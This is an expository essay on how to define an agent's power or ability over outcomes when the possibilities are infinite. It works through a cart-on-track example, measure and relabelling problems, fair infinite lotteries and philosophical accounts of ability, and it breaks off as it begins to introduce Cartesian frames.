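# Defining an agent's power over outcomes when possibilities are infinite

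## Power, outcomes and why infinite possibilities cannot simply be counted

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company, an animal or a machine running a control program. In ordinary speech, an agent has power over outcomes when it can bring about or prevent things that might have gone otherwise. Philosophers, economists and information theorists have tried to express this loose notion as a number so that they can compare agents. When only finitely many things can happen, they can count the outcomes an agent can bring about, or the share of cases in which it succeeds. But positions, speeds and dates can take infinitely many values, because they vary without gaps or without end, and the count is then the same for almost every agent.

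An outcome is a result described in as much detail as the purpose requires, and the outcome space is the set of all outcomes that an analyst treats as possible in a situation. A possible world is a complete way that everything could have gone. The outcome "the train arrives on time" holds in many possible worlds, which differ in other ways. "The driver could have made the train late" means that in some possible world with the same starting conditions, the driver acts differently and the train is late.

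An agent's "power" can mean at least three things: what it can do, how well it achieves its own goals, and how much difference it makes. An agent can have one of these without the others. A prisoner who wants only to sit in his cell achieves his goals completely but can do very little. A voter whose candidate wins by a million votes chose freely and got what she wanted, but the candidate would have won without her. Having one kind of power also doesn't guarantee having another. The forum post *three notions of power* describes Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, and he often sent them home with gifts worth more, which suggests that his dominance gave him little bargaining power.

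Defining power with a formula does not remove the ambiguity, because a sound definition can still address a different question from the one the reader has in mind. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions, including one by the mathematician Shapley and the economist Shubik that covers only the power that comes from a right to vote.

### A cart on a one-metre track

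An agent launches a cart along a level track one metre long. The launch speed v is a fraction of the top speed, from 0 to 1. Constant friction brings the cart to rest after a distance that grows with the square of the launch speed, so it stops at x = v² metres.

If the track had ten separate cells and the agent could make the cart stop in three of them, a score of 3/10 would be natural. The oldest account of probability is based on the same idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) defines the classical probability of an event as the fraction of all the possibilities in which the event occurs. Laplace's 1814 version uses a number of "equally possible" cases, presumably a finite one.

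The real track has infinitely many stopping points. Suppose one agent can stop the cart anywhere on it, while another has a weak spring and can reach only the first half. Pairing every point x of the whole track with the point x/2 gives each point exactly one partner in the first half, with no point of the first half left over. By cardinality, the usual standard for comparing infinite sets, the two agents can therefore reach equally many outcomes. Pairing x with x/1000 shows the same for an agent that cannot push the cart beyond the first millimetre. *Uniform probability in cosmology* (Wenmackers, 2023) describes Galileo's version of this puzzle. He asked whether there are fewer perfect squares than whole numbers, found arguments for both answers, and concluded that comparing infinite quantities is meaningless.

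The obvious remedy is to use length. A measure is a rule that gives sets of possibilities a size, so that the sizes of separate sets add up. Length, area and volume are measures, and a probability measure is one that gives the whole space size 1. If the size of the stretch from a to b is b − a, the agent with the weak spring scores 1/2 and its rival scores 1. Each point has size 0, but a stretch can still have positive size, because standard probability theory does not add up as many sizes as there are points on a line. Given the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, some scattered sets of points have no length, so this kind of measure covers only some sets, though this hardly matters for stretches of track.

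### The same track under another label

A more serious problem is that the cart's outcomes can naturally be described by launch speed or by stopping distance, and the length of an event depends on which one the analyst uses. The cart stops at x = 0.81 or beyond exactly when its launch speed is 0.9 or more, since 0.9² = 0.81. This same event takes up 10% of the range of speeds but 19% of the range of distances. Describing the same possibilities by another quantity is called relabelling, and it can change what counts as an even spread.

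Whether we measure possibilities by speed or by distance can also change which of two agents comes out ahead. One agent might have a weak spring that gives speeds from 0 to 0.4, so that the agent can stop the cart anywhere in the first 16 centimetres. Another might have a strong spring that gives speeds from 0.8 to 1, so that the agent can stop the cart anywhere from 64 centimetres to the end. The agent with the weak spring commands 40% of the possibilities by speed, compared with 20% for the other agent, but only 16% by distance, compared with 36%.

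Probability theorists know this difficulty from the principle of indifference, the rule that alternatives get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. In the classic example, Bertrand's paradox, the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on which quantity is assumed to be uniformly distributed. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, holds that there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox, which he calls Distinction and Well-posing, and argues that the main attempt at the Distinction strategy fails.

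*Uncountable Problems* (Norton, 2021) analyses outcomes labelled by the numbers from 0 to 1, and on that analysis the cart is hardly a special case. If a smooth relabelling turns x into y, an even spread over x remains even over y only where |dx/dy| = 1. Only y = x and y = 1 − x meet this condition everywhere. For the cart, the corresponding rate is 2v, which equals 1 at only one speed.

Norton argues that no mathematical property makes one label the right one. The argument uses a relabelling that undoes itself when applied twice, such as y = √(1 − x²). This maps values of x between 0 and 0.5 to values of y between about 0.87 and 1, so a distribution that is even over x is uneven over y. But the formula for x in terms of y is the same as the formula for y in terms of x, so y shares any mathematical property cited in favour of x.

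A fact about the situation can settle which measure to use. Norton's examples include a steel beam with randomly scattered defects, which is equally likely to break in portions of equal length, and a dart board of 144 square inches, where enough random disturbance gives each square inch a 1/144 chance of being hit. In such cases the physical process determines the measure. For the cart, a known wobble in the launching mechanism could likewise determine the chance of each stopping point. It is less clear that such a fact fixes how much power an agent has when it sets the speed deliberately. No random process is at work then, so the analyst has to say why the measure should be spread evenly over distance or over speed.

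### The fair infinite lottery

Outcomes can also form an endless list. Suppose the track runs on forever in one-metre cells, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the top speed has no limit. A neutral starting point would give every cell the same probability p, but the standard axioms of probability, which Kolmogorov published in 1933, rule this out. They require the whole space to have probability 1. They also require probability to be countably additive, which means that the probability of an endless list of non-overlapping sets taken together is the sum of their probabilities.

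Suppose each cell has probability p. If p is greater than 0, then some whole number N is larger than 1/p, and the first N cells together have probability Np, which is impossible because it exceeds 1. If p = 0, then the sum over all the cells is 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, although the whole track must have probability 1. Since p cannot be negative, no countably additive probability treats all the cells alike.

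The proof needs only finite sums to rule out a positive p, but it needs the rule for infinite sums to rule out p = 0. Wenmackers notes that the same obstacle prevents a uniform probability over an infinite line, because such a line is an infinite row of unit intervals. Spaces with infinitely many dimensions have no uniform measure of the usual kind.

### Ways out and their costs

The simplest solution is to give up equal weights. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1 and satisfy every axiom. But an agent's score then depends heavily on the weights. An agent that can stop the cart only in odd-numbered cells scores 2/3, and one that can stop it only in even-numbered cells scores 1/3, although the agents differ only in how their cells are numbered. Other weights would give other scores, but no choice of weights can avoid favoring some cells over others. Because the weights add up to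 1, for any fraction, however small, the cells beyond some finite point must together have less than that fraction of the weight, so agents that differ only far down the track get nearly equal scores. Weighting possibilities by how simply they can be described makes the inequality less arbitrary but doesn't remove it.

Number theorists can treat the cells equally by using natural density, which is the fraction of the first n numbers that belong to a set, in the limit as n grows. Even numbers have density 1/2, any finite set has density 0, and any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers has density 1. Some sets have no density, such as the numbers that begin with the digit 1, whose share swings forever between about 1/9 and 5/9. The limit also depends on the order of the list. If one lists two odd numbers, then one even number, and repeats this pattern, the even numbers have density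 1/3. The physicist Edwin Jaynes remarked that reordering can give the chance of an even integer any value between 0 and 1.

In *The Measure Problem*, Pruss (2013) illustrates how density depends on order with an example about infinitely many red and blue balls. One ball contains your name, and you win a million dollars if it is blue. You can arrange the balls however you like, so you put red ones at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and blue ones in all the remaining positions. The density of blue is now 1, but rearranging the balls has not improved your chances of winning.

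### Dropping the rule for endless sums

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian probabilist, proposed requiring additivity only for finitely many sets, not for infinite lists of them. Each cell may then have probability 0 while the whole track has probability 1. One can extend natural density to every set of cells, including those without a density, but there is more than one way to do it. De Finetti saw no reason to forbid treating infinitely many alternatives alike. Kolmogorov himself had called his restriction to countably additive models arbitrary, and thought the axiom's empirical meaning almost impossible to explain.

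If probabilities are only finitely additive, the probability of a whole can exceed the sum of the probabilities of its infinitely many parts. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) gives the example of an endless series of trials in which each trial has probability 0 of success, but the probability that some trial succeeds is 1. A success is then certain to come, and for any given trial, the first success is certain to come later. An agent in this situation would have no power to succeed at any given attempt but complete power to succeed eventually.

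Betting raises a further problem. In a game that Pruss describes, you and an opponent each draw a number from the fair infinite lottery, and the larger number wins. You look at yours first. Whatever it is, only finitely many numbers are less than or equal to it, so you become certain that your opponent's is larger. Suppose you are also offered a bet in which you receive $1 if your opponent has the larger number and pay $1000 if you do. Nobody would accept it before the draw. But you would accept it after seeing any number, and since you know this in advance, you should be willing to pay $500 to avoid looking.

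The property that fails here is conglomerability, which requires that if every possible answer to a question would leave your confidence in something at or above a certain level, your confidence is at least that high before you hear the answer. According to *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025), a finitely additive probability without this property is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look favourable when made but together guarantee a loss. Pruss cites a theorem that every probability that is finitely but not countably additive violates conglomerability for some question. These are objections to using such probabilities to guide belief, and a measure of power need not guide anyone's bets. The more direct drawback for measuring power is that every agent that can reach only finitely many cells scores 0, whether it can reach one or a million.

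### Infinitesimal chances

That tie disappears if probabilities may be infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than every fraction 1/n. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, 2011) gives axioms for such probabilities and applies them to the fair lottery. It uses an infinite number α as the size of the set of all whole numbers. Each ticket then has probability 1/α, a set of k tickets has probability k/α, and every nonempty set of tickets has a positive probability. This notion of size differs from cardinality because a set is always larger than any of its proper subsets. An agent that can reach three cells now scores higher than one that can reach two, by the infinitesimal amount 1/α.

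The probabilities are a special kind of limit over finite lotteries, and they depend on which finite lotteries are chosen. If every chosen lottery has an even number of tickets, the even numbers have probability exactly 1/2. If every one has an odd number of tickets, the even numbers have probability 1/2 − 1/(2α), because each lottery contains one more odd number than even numbers. Lotteries with n! tickets (1, 2, 6, 24 and so on) give the multiples of every k a probability of exactly 1/k. Rounding off the infinitesimals turns any of these probabilities into a finitely additive one of de Finetti's kind.

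Infinitesimals do not solve the cart's labelling problem either. Benci and colleagues build their lottery on the real numbers from evenly spaced grids, so the size of an interval is proportional to its length, up to an infinitesimal. A grid evenly spaced in speed would make size proportional to the range of speeds instead.

Critics also object on grounds of symmetry. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. If every sequence of results has a positive chance, then "heads on every toss" must be half as probable as "heads on every toss after the first". Timothy Williamson objected in 2007 that both events consist of an endless run of heads at one-second intervals, so they should have the same chance. Bottazzi and Katz (2025) reply in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* that this similarity comes from the model, which numbers the tosses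 1, 2, 3, … so that one can shift the whole series by one place. Other models of a vast number of tosses do not allow this shift.

Bottazzi and Katz's reply has some force against Williamson, but they concede much of what matters here. They show that no selection of the commonly assumed requirements singles out one model of a pointer spun fairly on a dial, whether the model's probabilities are ordinary real numbers or include infinitesimals.

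### Giving up addition

John Norton defines fairness more strictly than any of these proposals do. In *Infinite Lottery Machines* (2021), he requires label independence, which means that if the machine favours no outcome, every truth about the chances must stay true however the number labels are shuffled. He then shows that chances meeting this requirement cannot be additive, even over finitely many sets.

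The argument starts from four sets, each containing every fourth number: 1, 5, 9, … ; 2, 6, 10, … ; 3, 7, 11, … ; and 4, 8, 12, … . A shuffle can exchange any two of these sets, so if shuffles leave chances unchanged, all four have the same chance. If chances also add up, each set has a chance of 1/4. But the numbers 1, 5, 9, … form an endless list, and so do all the remaining numbers together, so another shuffle can exchange these two lists. Their chances must then be equal, which contradicts the 1/4 and 3/4 that addition gives them. Pruss states the general theorem that, on an endless list of outcomes, no additive probability defined for even one infinite set with an infinite complement is unaffected by every shuffle.

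Norton replaces probabilities with an ordered scale of chance values. Every set of n outcomes has the value V<sub>n</sub>, every set that leaves out exactly n outcomes has the value V<sub>−n</sub>, and every infinite set with an infinite complement has the value V<sub>∞</sub>, which he reads as "as likely as not". The powers of ten therefore have the same chance as all other numbers combined. A similar argument for intervals between 0 and 1 gives the same neutral value to every interval except the whole, so an agent confined to one centimetre of the cart's track would have the same power as an agent that can reach any of 99.

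Wenmackers objects that Norton has changed the question. She takes a fair lottery on the whole numbers to require only that single numbers have equal chances, and argues that the numbers' own order can fix the limits. Norton replies that some infinite sets in science have no such order, such as the separate "pocket universes" in some theories of cosmic inflation. For power, the dispute depends on whether the labels reflect a physical order, as with cells along a track, or an order chosen by whoever compiled the list, as with all the things a government could do.

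Four agents on the endless track show how far the proposals diverge. The entries follow from the rules above.

| Cells the agent can reach | Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Density with finite additivity | Infinitesimal probability | Label-independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 only | 1/2 | 0 | 1/α | V<sub>1</sub> |
| Cells 1 to 1000 | just under 1 | 0 | 1000/α | V<sub>1000</sub> |
| All even cells | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 or 1/2 − 1/(2α) | V<sub>∞</sub> |
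| All cells except cell 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 − 1/α | V<sub>−1</sub> |

### Tests for a definition of power

A definition of power over infinitely many possibilities should give different scores to agents that plainly differ in power, such as one that can set the cart's speed at will and one whose dial is stuck. Philosophers of probability have a related requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as non-triviality. It requires an account of probability to at least allow for values other than 0 and 1.

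The power score should also stay the same when the outcomes are relabelled. If the agent with the weak spring has more power when we describe the cart by speed but less when we describe it by distance, the score depends on the description as much as on the agent. A definition that fails this test can still be useful if something outside it determines which description to use.

The definition needs an extra choice, which may be a set of weights, an order for the outcomes, a family of finite approximations or a privileged quantity such as distance. Facts about the situation sometimes settle this choice, as they do for the steel beam. Otherwise the analyst makes it, and two analysts who choose differently can disagree about which agent is more powerful even when they agree about everything each agent can do.

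## Ability as the share of possible situations in which an agent succeeds

One way to define an agent's power is by how reliably it does what it intends, which philosophers study under the name of ability. People keep many abilities while not using them, so a definition has to cover possible situations as well as actual ones. A natural score is the share of those situations in which the agent succeeds. When there are infinitely many situations, defining that share again requires a measure.

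Philosophers also distinguish between general and specific abilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a ball and racquet has the specific ability to serve. An equally well-trained player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has only the general ability.

### Possibility is too weak and a conditional too rigid

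On the existential analysis, an agent can do something if it does so in at least one accessible world, meaning a possible world that keeps the agent's make-up and present circumstances the same. A penguin cannot fly because it flies in no world that leaves its body unchanged. The problem with this analysis is that one lucky success is enough for ability. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, describes Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. Nothing about her body or surroundings rules out a bullseye on the next throw, so on this analysis she is certainly able to hit it, but few people would agree if she claimed she could. Similarly, on the cart's track, an agent whose launcher fires at a random speed would count as able to stop the cart at every point, just like an agent with perfect control.

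There is also a logical objection, which Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, takes from Anthony Kenny. If it is possible that one of two things happens, then the first is possible or the second is, but ability doesn't follow this rule. Someone who can hit a dartboard may be unable to hit any particular square millimetre of it, even though each hit lands on one or another.

The conditional analysis, which goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore, requires more than a single possible world in which the agent succeeds. On this analysis, an agent is able to do something if it would do it when it tried. The agent with the random launcher therefore lacks the ability to stop the cart at the half-metre mark, because trying would not reliably succeed. But the analysis wrongly attributes abilities to agents who cannot try. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls,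 which remind him of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but he is unable to choose to. Jaster makes the same point with a coma patient. In the worlds most like ours in which the patient intends to raise her arm, she is awake and her arm goes up.

The conditional can also be false when the agent has the ability. A good golfer who tries and misses an easy putt presumably had the ability to hole it, but it is false that she would have holed it if she had tried, because she did try. The conditional does not allow for degrees of ability either. As Vetter (2011) explains in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, the standard reading makes "it would happen if…" true only when it happens in all the closest worlds that meet the condition. The conditional is therefore false both for an agent that fails in one of a hundred such worlds and for one that fails in all of them.

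### Jaster's success view

Jaster defines ability by a proportion of situations instead of by success in "some world" or "all the closest worlds". On her success view, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if it succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do it. A situation is a stretch of time within a possible world. Jaster counts situations instead of worlds because an agent can have the same intention on many occasions in one world. The agent's success rate is P/I, where I is the size of the set of relevant situations in which it has the intention, and P is the size of the subset in which it succeeds.

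This rate differs from the agent's track record, which covers only what has happened and is evidence for the rate. A golfer who has holed her only putt has a perfect record, but she may miss most of the putts she could face.

The context determines which situations are relevant. Jaster's example is Fred, who is good at handstands but has a broken arm. If we hold only his muscles and sense of balance fixed, he succeeds in most situations where he intends a handstand, so he has the general ability. If we also hold the broken arm fixed, he fails, so he lacks the specific ability. For the coma patient, we hold the coma fixed, so she has the intention in none of the relevant situations. I is therefore 0 and P/I is undefined. Since she has no sufficiently high success rate, she lacks the ability, which is the right result.

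Jaster defines ability in terms of intentions rather than desires or attempts for two reasons. A person who wants to go dancing may stay in bed because they want to sleep more, which doesn't show whether they can dance. An attempt is arguably an action itself, so a definition based on attempts would have to explain what makes an agent able to attempt something, and then what makes it able to attempt the attempt.

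On the success view, ability comes in degrees, and a higher success rate means a greater ability. Jaster adds that quality can matter as well as reliability. She offers a toy formula, SR = (m × R) + (n × A), where R is the share of successes, A is the average quality of all performances, with failures counted as 0, and m and n are weights that reflect what matters in the context. Suppose one archer hits the target in 80% of situations with hits worth 0.5 each (R = 0.8, A = 0.4), and another hits it in 60% with perfect hits (R = 0.6, A = 0.6). They tie if the weights are equal, the first scores higher if m is larger, and the second scores higher if n is larger.

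### Proportions among infinite sets

Jaster raises the problem of infinity against her own view, using her ability to jump as the example. In the relevant situations, her muscles stay the same but the length of each hair on her head varies. Length varies continuously, so there are infinitely many relevant situations, infinitely many in which she intends to jump, and infinitely many in which she jumps. She takes the proportion of one infinite set in another to always be 1. Infinity divided by infinity is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, but whether the ratio is 1 or undefined, it cannot distinguish a good jumper from a bad one.

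She replies in part that other theories have the same problem. Ernest Sosa, John Greco and John Maier also define abilities by a range or proportion of situations. Theories of dispositions, which are properties such as fragility that an object has even when nothing brings them out, also appeal to a range or proportion of situations. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, reject the idea that "fragile" means "would break if dropped", even when the conditional describes the drop exactly. One of their examples is a sturdy concrete block that nobody would call fragile because it survives heavy blows, although it would shatter if it landed on one corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. They propose that an object has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the cases in which the trigger occurs.

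The agreement shows that proportions are useful, but it doesn't show that they are well defined or settle what counts as a case. Vetter argues that each case must be a complete possible world, centred on the object at a certain time. Suppose a glass has a 99% chance of breaking in every kind of drop, where a kind specifies the height, the floor and so on. It isn't strictly true of any kind that the glass would break, because the glass survives in a few worlds of each kind. Counting kinds would therefore wrongly imply that the glass isn't fragile, while counting complete worlds makes it fragile because it breaks in about 99% of them.

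Complete worlds, however, differ in every detail, including the hairs on Jaster's head. Manley and Wasserman had suggested that cases need not specify facts that play no causal role in the result. Cases could then leave out the hairs, but not the height of the drop or the hardness of the floor, which also vary continuously and do affect whether the glass breaks. The problem is therefore harder to avoid than Jaster's example suggests.

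Jaster's main reply uses measure theory and depends on the work of John Bigelow. In *Possible Worlds Foundations for Probability* (1976), Bigelow proposed that probabilities can be derived from how similar possible worlds are to one another. In *Semantics of probability* (1977), he gave a more direct construction using standard measure theory. Degrees of similarity between worlds generate measures on sets of worlds, and these measures satisfy the axioms of probability. Jaster treats dissimilarity as distance, so that a set of situations covers a region with a size. The success rate is then the size of the region in which the agent succeeds, divided by the size of the whole region in which it has the intention.

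One standard way to turn distances into sizes is to cover each set with small pieces of equal width, count the pieces, and compare the counts for two sets as the pieces shrink. Two infinite sets can then differ in size, and an agent can score 0.3 or 0.9. This method still requires a choice of distances. Jaster says that finding a similarity measure that gives the right distances for a given purpose is "far from trivial" and would require another book. The axioms of probability don't settle the choice either, because many different measures satisfy them.

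### The success rate of a cart launcher

In the cart example, that choice greatly changes the share of situations in which the agent succeeds. Suppose the agent's launcher is so worn that, whatever the agent intends, the launch speed could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and nobody knows how often each speed occurs. The agent intends to stop the cart in the second half of the track. Stopping distance is the square of the speed, so the agent succeeds when the speed is about 0.71 or more. It succeeds in about 29% of situations if we spread them evenly over speed, but in 50% if we spread them evenly over stopping distance.

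Now suppose the agent intends to stop the cart in the first quarter of the track, which requires a speed of 0.5 or less. It succeeds in 50% of situations when we measure them by speed and 25% when we measure them by distance. If the context requires a success rate of at least 40% for an ability, then measuring by speed makes the agent able to stop the cart in the first quarter but not in the second half, and the reverse is true when we measure by distance. The description can therefore affect both the degree of an ability and whether the agent has it at all.

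The choice of measure makes no difference for agents that always succeed or always fail. An agent with perfect control succeeds in every relevant situation and scores 1 on any measure, while an agent whose dial is stuck at 0 never gets the cart past halfway and scores 0. The choice matters for agents that succeed in only some situations. These include nearly every real agent, and a graded definition is supposed to compare them.

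### What could fix the measure

Jaster already relies on context to select the relevant situations, the threshold and the weights for quality, so it would be natural to let context select the measure too. Distance seems the obvious quantity in a conversation about getting the cart to the far end, while an engineer calibrating the spring will think in terms of speed. This is a plausible account of how people talk but a less satisfactory definition of power, because the same agent's score changes with the purpose of the conversation. Context may also fail to select a measure, because a conversation can settle which facts to hold fixed without settling how to weight the situations.

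Similarity between worlds does not solve the problem on its own either. Suppose we launch a cart at speeds 0.1 and 0.2, and then at speeds 0.8 and 0.9. The speeds differ by the same amount in each pair, but the cart's stopping points are 3 centimetres apart in the first pair and 17 centimetres apart in the second. The launches in the two pairs are therefore equally similar if we compare speeds, but those in the first pair are more similar if we compare distances. Physics uses both quantities, since the cart's momentum is proportional to its speed, and its energy at launch is proportional to the distance it travels before constant friction stops it.

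Giving more weight to situations that resemble the actual one would not avoid the question, because it would still require a standard of resemblance. It would also abandon part of the success view, since Jaster insists that a success in a relevant but less similar situation counts as much as one in the most similar situation.

Physical chance works better, as with Norton's steel beam. If tests show that the worn launcher produces all speeds equally often, the chance of stopping the cart in the second half is 29%, whether we describe the outcomes by speed or by distance. We can learn such a chance from a long track record without choosing a measure, because there are finitely many actual attempts and we can count them.

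But a random process varies only some of the facts that differ between relevant situations. Fred's general ability to do a handstand covers situations on grass, sand and the deck of a ship, and no physical process selects among these with fixed chances. Determinism also creates a difficulty, because if the exact state of the launcher determines the speed in advance, the chance of success given that state is either 0 or 1. To get a number in between, the analyst has to leave some details of the state unspecified and choose probabilities for them.

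If physical chance fixes the measure, it also makes the appeal to proportions of worlds unnecessary. A reader's comment on the blog post *Two arguments against modeling probabilities by size of propositions* suggests that the size of a set of possibilities will always match its probability only if we stipulate that size is measured by probability. Jaster seems willing to do without proportions, since she says she would work with probabilities instead if proportions of worlds turned out not to make sense.

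### When an agent fails even to try

The success view faces another objection even if every proportion is well defined. In *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, Storrs-Fox (2023) uses "fallibility" to mean how liable an ability is to fail on a specific occasion. He argues against any account that defines fallibility as the share of failures among the realistic situations in which the agent tries, decides or intends to act. Realistic situations are those that don't differ from the actual one in ways that matter to the ability. Jaster's view is the most detailed account of this kind.

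He tests it with two characters based on Lehrer's example. Daniel has the aversion to red sugar balls and cannot even try to take one, although he would certainly succeed if he tried. The account can handle this case. Situations in which Daniel lacks his aversion are excluded as unrealistic, and he never tries in the ones that remain, so he counts as totally unable to take one, much as the coma patient does for Jaster.

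Emma has no aversion, and she too is certain to take a red sugar ball if she tries. But trying depends on a long series of mental steps outside her conscious control, and there is a small risk that an error in one of them will distract or confuse her before she tries. Her ability is therefore slightly fallible. The account instead implies that she is totally unable if there are no realistic situations in which she tries, and infallible if there are any, because she succeeds in all of them. Storrs-Fox calls this the Graded Obstruction Problem.

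Suppose there are only 100 possible situations, all equally weighted. Emma tries to take the ball and succeeds in 95 of them, and in the other 5 she is too distracted to try. The account divides 95 successes by 95 attempts and mistakenly gives her a perfect score, even though in 5 situations she ends up without the ball through no choice of her own. Likewise, a cart operator who hits the mark whenever he tries but absent-mindedly forgets one launch in twenty would score as highly as one who never forgets.

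Jaster recognises that the ability to form an intention may also be fallible, but she treats this separately because forming an intention is not an intentional action. She tentatively suggests measuring this ability by how often the agent forms the intention when it has overriding reason to do so. One could then combine the two measures. Storrs-Fox doubts that this would work. Someone may have overriding reason to eat his spinach and still not intend to, simply because he dislikes it, and this need not show any inability. Someone else may form the intention easily in ordinary life but freeze under pressure when the reason becomes overriding. The combined score would make the first person's ability look more fallible than it is, and it would measure the second person's ability as altered by the pressure.

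### Fragile successes

Storrs-Fox's alternative starts from successes instead of attempts. A success is fragile to the extent that it could easily have failed to happen. An action's fragility in a given situation is the share of close situations in which it doesn't happen, leaving out those in which the agent intentionally does something else. The fallibility of the ability is the lowest fragility among all the realistic situations in which the agent performs the action. If there are no such situations, the agent is totally unable to perform it.

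This gives the right result for Emma. When she is too distracted to try, she unintentionally fails to take the ball, so those situations count against her. If the 100 situations above are the close ones, her fragility is 5%. Deliberate failures don't count against an agent. Storrs-Fox imagines a professional golfer, Bennett, who might easily have missed a short putt on purpose to spare her opponent's feelings. This possibility doesn't make her any less able to hole it.

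Storrs-Fox chooses the lowest fragility partly because an agent may have several ways to succeed. A golfer who can reliably hole a putt with an ordinary shot doesn't become worse at holing it by learning an unreliable trick shot. The choice also fits the standard linguistic theory of "can", under which one relevant possible success is enough to make a "can" sentence true. He keeps that theory but requires that the success not be too fragile, which rules out Susie's lucky bullseye.

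This account needs a measure too. Fragility is a share of close situations, of which there are usually infinitely many, and Storrs-Fox says that he assumes such proportions make sense, citing Bigelow. On the cart's track, though, the choice of measure often matters less than it does for the success view. Suppose a launcher is accurate to within 0.1 of the intended speed, and that the close situations are those with a launch speed within 0.1 of the actual one. A launch at 0.75 takes the cart past halfway. The close speeds run from 0.65 to 0.85, and those below about 0.71 are failures, which make up about 29% of the close situations by speed and 26% by distance. The two figures are similar because the smooth curve relating distance to speed is nearly straight over a short range. If the agent launches at 0.85 instead, every close situation is a success, so the lowest fragility is 0 on either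 measure.

For a narrower target, between 50 and 60 centimetres, no launch is completely safe. The lowest fragility is about 66% by speed and 65% by distance, so the two measures still nearly agree. If all the worn launcher's possible speeds count as close, the measures disagree as much as they did originally, and stopping the cart in the second half has a fragility of 71% by speed and 50% by distance. The analyst must also decide how far the close situations extend, which Storrs-Fox leaves to context and to how similar the causes of success and failure are.

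There may be an endless series of possible successes, each less fragile than the one before, so that none is the least fragile. Storrs-Fox would then say only that the fallibility is no greater than any value in the series, and that its exact value is vague. One could instead use the limit that the values approach, although no possible success would have exactly that fragility.

### Whether ability requires control

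Storrs-Fox and Jaster both deny that a lucky success is enough for ability. Many philosophers say this is because ability requires control. Others hold that an agent who tries to do something and does it, even by luck, was able to do it, a principle Mandelkern calls Success. The dispute is about specific abilities, since everyone agrees that one bullseye doesn't prove a general ability to hit bullseyes.

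Kenny's example of a shuffled deck supports the view that ability requires control. Alice is about to draw a card without looking. It seems false that she can draw a red card, and equally false that she can draw a black one, because she has no control over the colour. But she will draw one or the other. If she is trying to draw either colour, say because a heart or a club would win, Success implies that one of the two claims is true.

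Mandelkern defends Success by asking how probable such claims are. If ability required control, we could be sure that Susie is unable to hit the bullseye on her next throw, and the chance that she is able would be 0. Mandelkern finds it natural to say instead that the chance is 0.1%. He argues that this is distinct from the chance that she will hit it. If there is only a 50% chance that she throws, the chance of a bullseye falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit one still seems to be 0.1%. For Alice, each claim has a 50% chance of being true. We hesitate to assert either because we don't know which is true, not because both are false.

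Mandelkern relies on his own intuitions, informal polling and a few speakers of Hindi and French, so a larger study could still overturn his conclusion. Defenders of control can also appeal to Alfred Mele's distinction, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, between simple ability and intentional ability, which requires control. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to do so only in the simple sense. Mandelkern replies that if "able" had a sense that required control, it would be coherent to say that there is no chance at all that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye but that she might hit it, and this doesn't sound coherent.

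For measuring power, the two sides differ less than they appear to. Mandelkern holds that, in ordinary cases, the probability that an agent is able to do something equals the probability that it does it if it tries. When physical chance fixes the measure, this probability is also the agent's reliability on Jaster's view, apart from the difference between trying and intending. Susie has the ability to a very low degree on Jaster's view, and has a very low probability of having it on Mandelkern's. But once her dart has landed in the bullseye, Success implies that she was able to hit it on that throw, just as a champion would be. The yes-or-no verdict no longer distinguishes them, so a comparison of their power has to use the probability before the throw.

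Mandelkern accepts that this equality has exceptions. Suppose someone in a lift doesn't know that the buttons for the second and third floors are cross-wired. If she tries to go to the second floor she will fail, but she can get there by trying to go to the third. He therefore favours a conditional analysis that he developed with colleagues in 2017. It says that an agent can do something if there is some available action such that, if the agent tries that action, it does that thing.

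The result then depends on how one divides the available actions. Suppose Jim faces ten buttons, one of which turns on an autopilot, and he doesn't know which. If the available action is "press a button", the chance that he can turn on the autopilot is 10%. If each button is a separate action, he certainly can, because one of them works. Grouping the buttons in pairs would give 50%, but nobody seems to understand "Jim can turn on the autopilot" that way. Mandelkern suspects that speakers use only the coarsest division or the finest.

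For the cart, the coarsest division contains little more than "launch" and "don't launch", and the chance of success depends on how the launch speed varies. The finest division treats every speed as a separate action. If the launcher is accurate, an agent can then stop the cart at any point for which a suitable speed exists, even if it doesn't know which speed that is. These points are the same whether we label the actions by speed or by distance, so finding them requires no measure.

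## Power as the set of outcomes an agent can choose or guarantee

We can describe an agent's power by the set of outcomes it can bring about, such as the points where it can stop a cart. One agent has more power than another if it can bring about everything the other can and something else. This comparison doesn't require measuring the sets, so it works the same way for ten outcomes as for infinitely many. But often each agent can bring about something the other can't, and the comparison doesn't rank them. Economists who wanted to rank such pairs had to find a way to measure the sets.

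### Cartesian frames

An outcome usually depends on more than the agent's choice. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) represents this with a frame, which consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a rule that assigns a possible world a·e to each option a and state e. We can picture a frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. A later paper with the same title (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) points out that the definition doesn't limit the number of rows or columns, so the table may be infinite.

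The frame gives exact meanings to three kinds of power over a set S of worlds:

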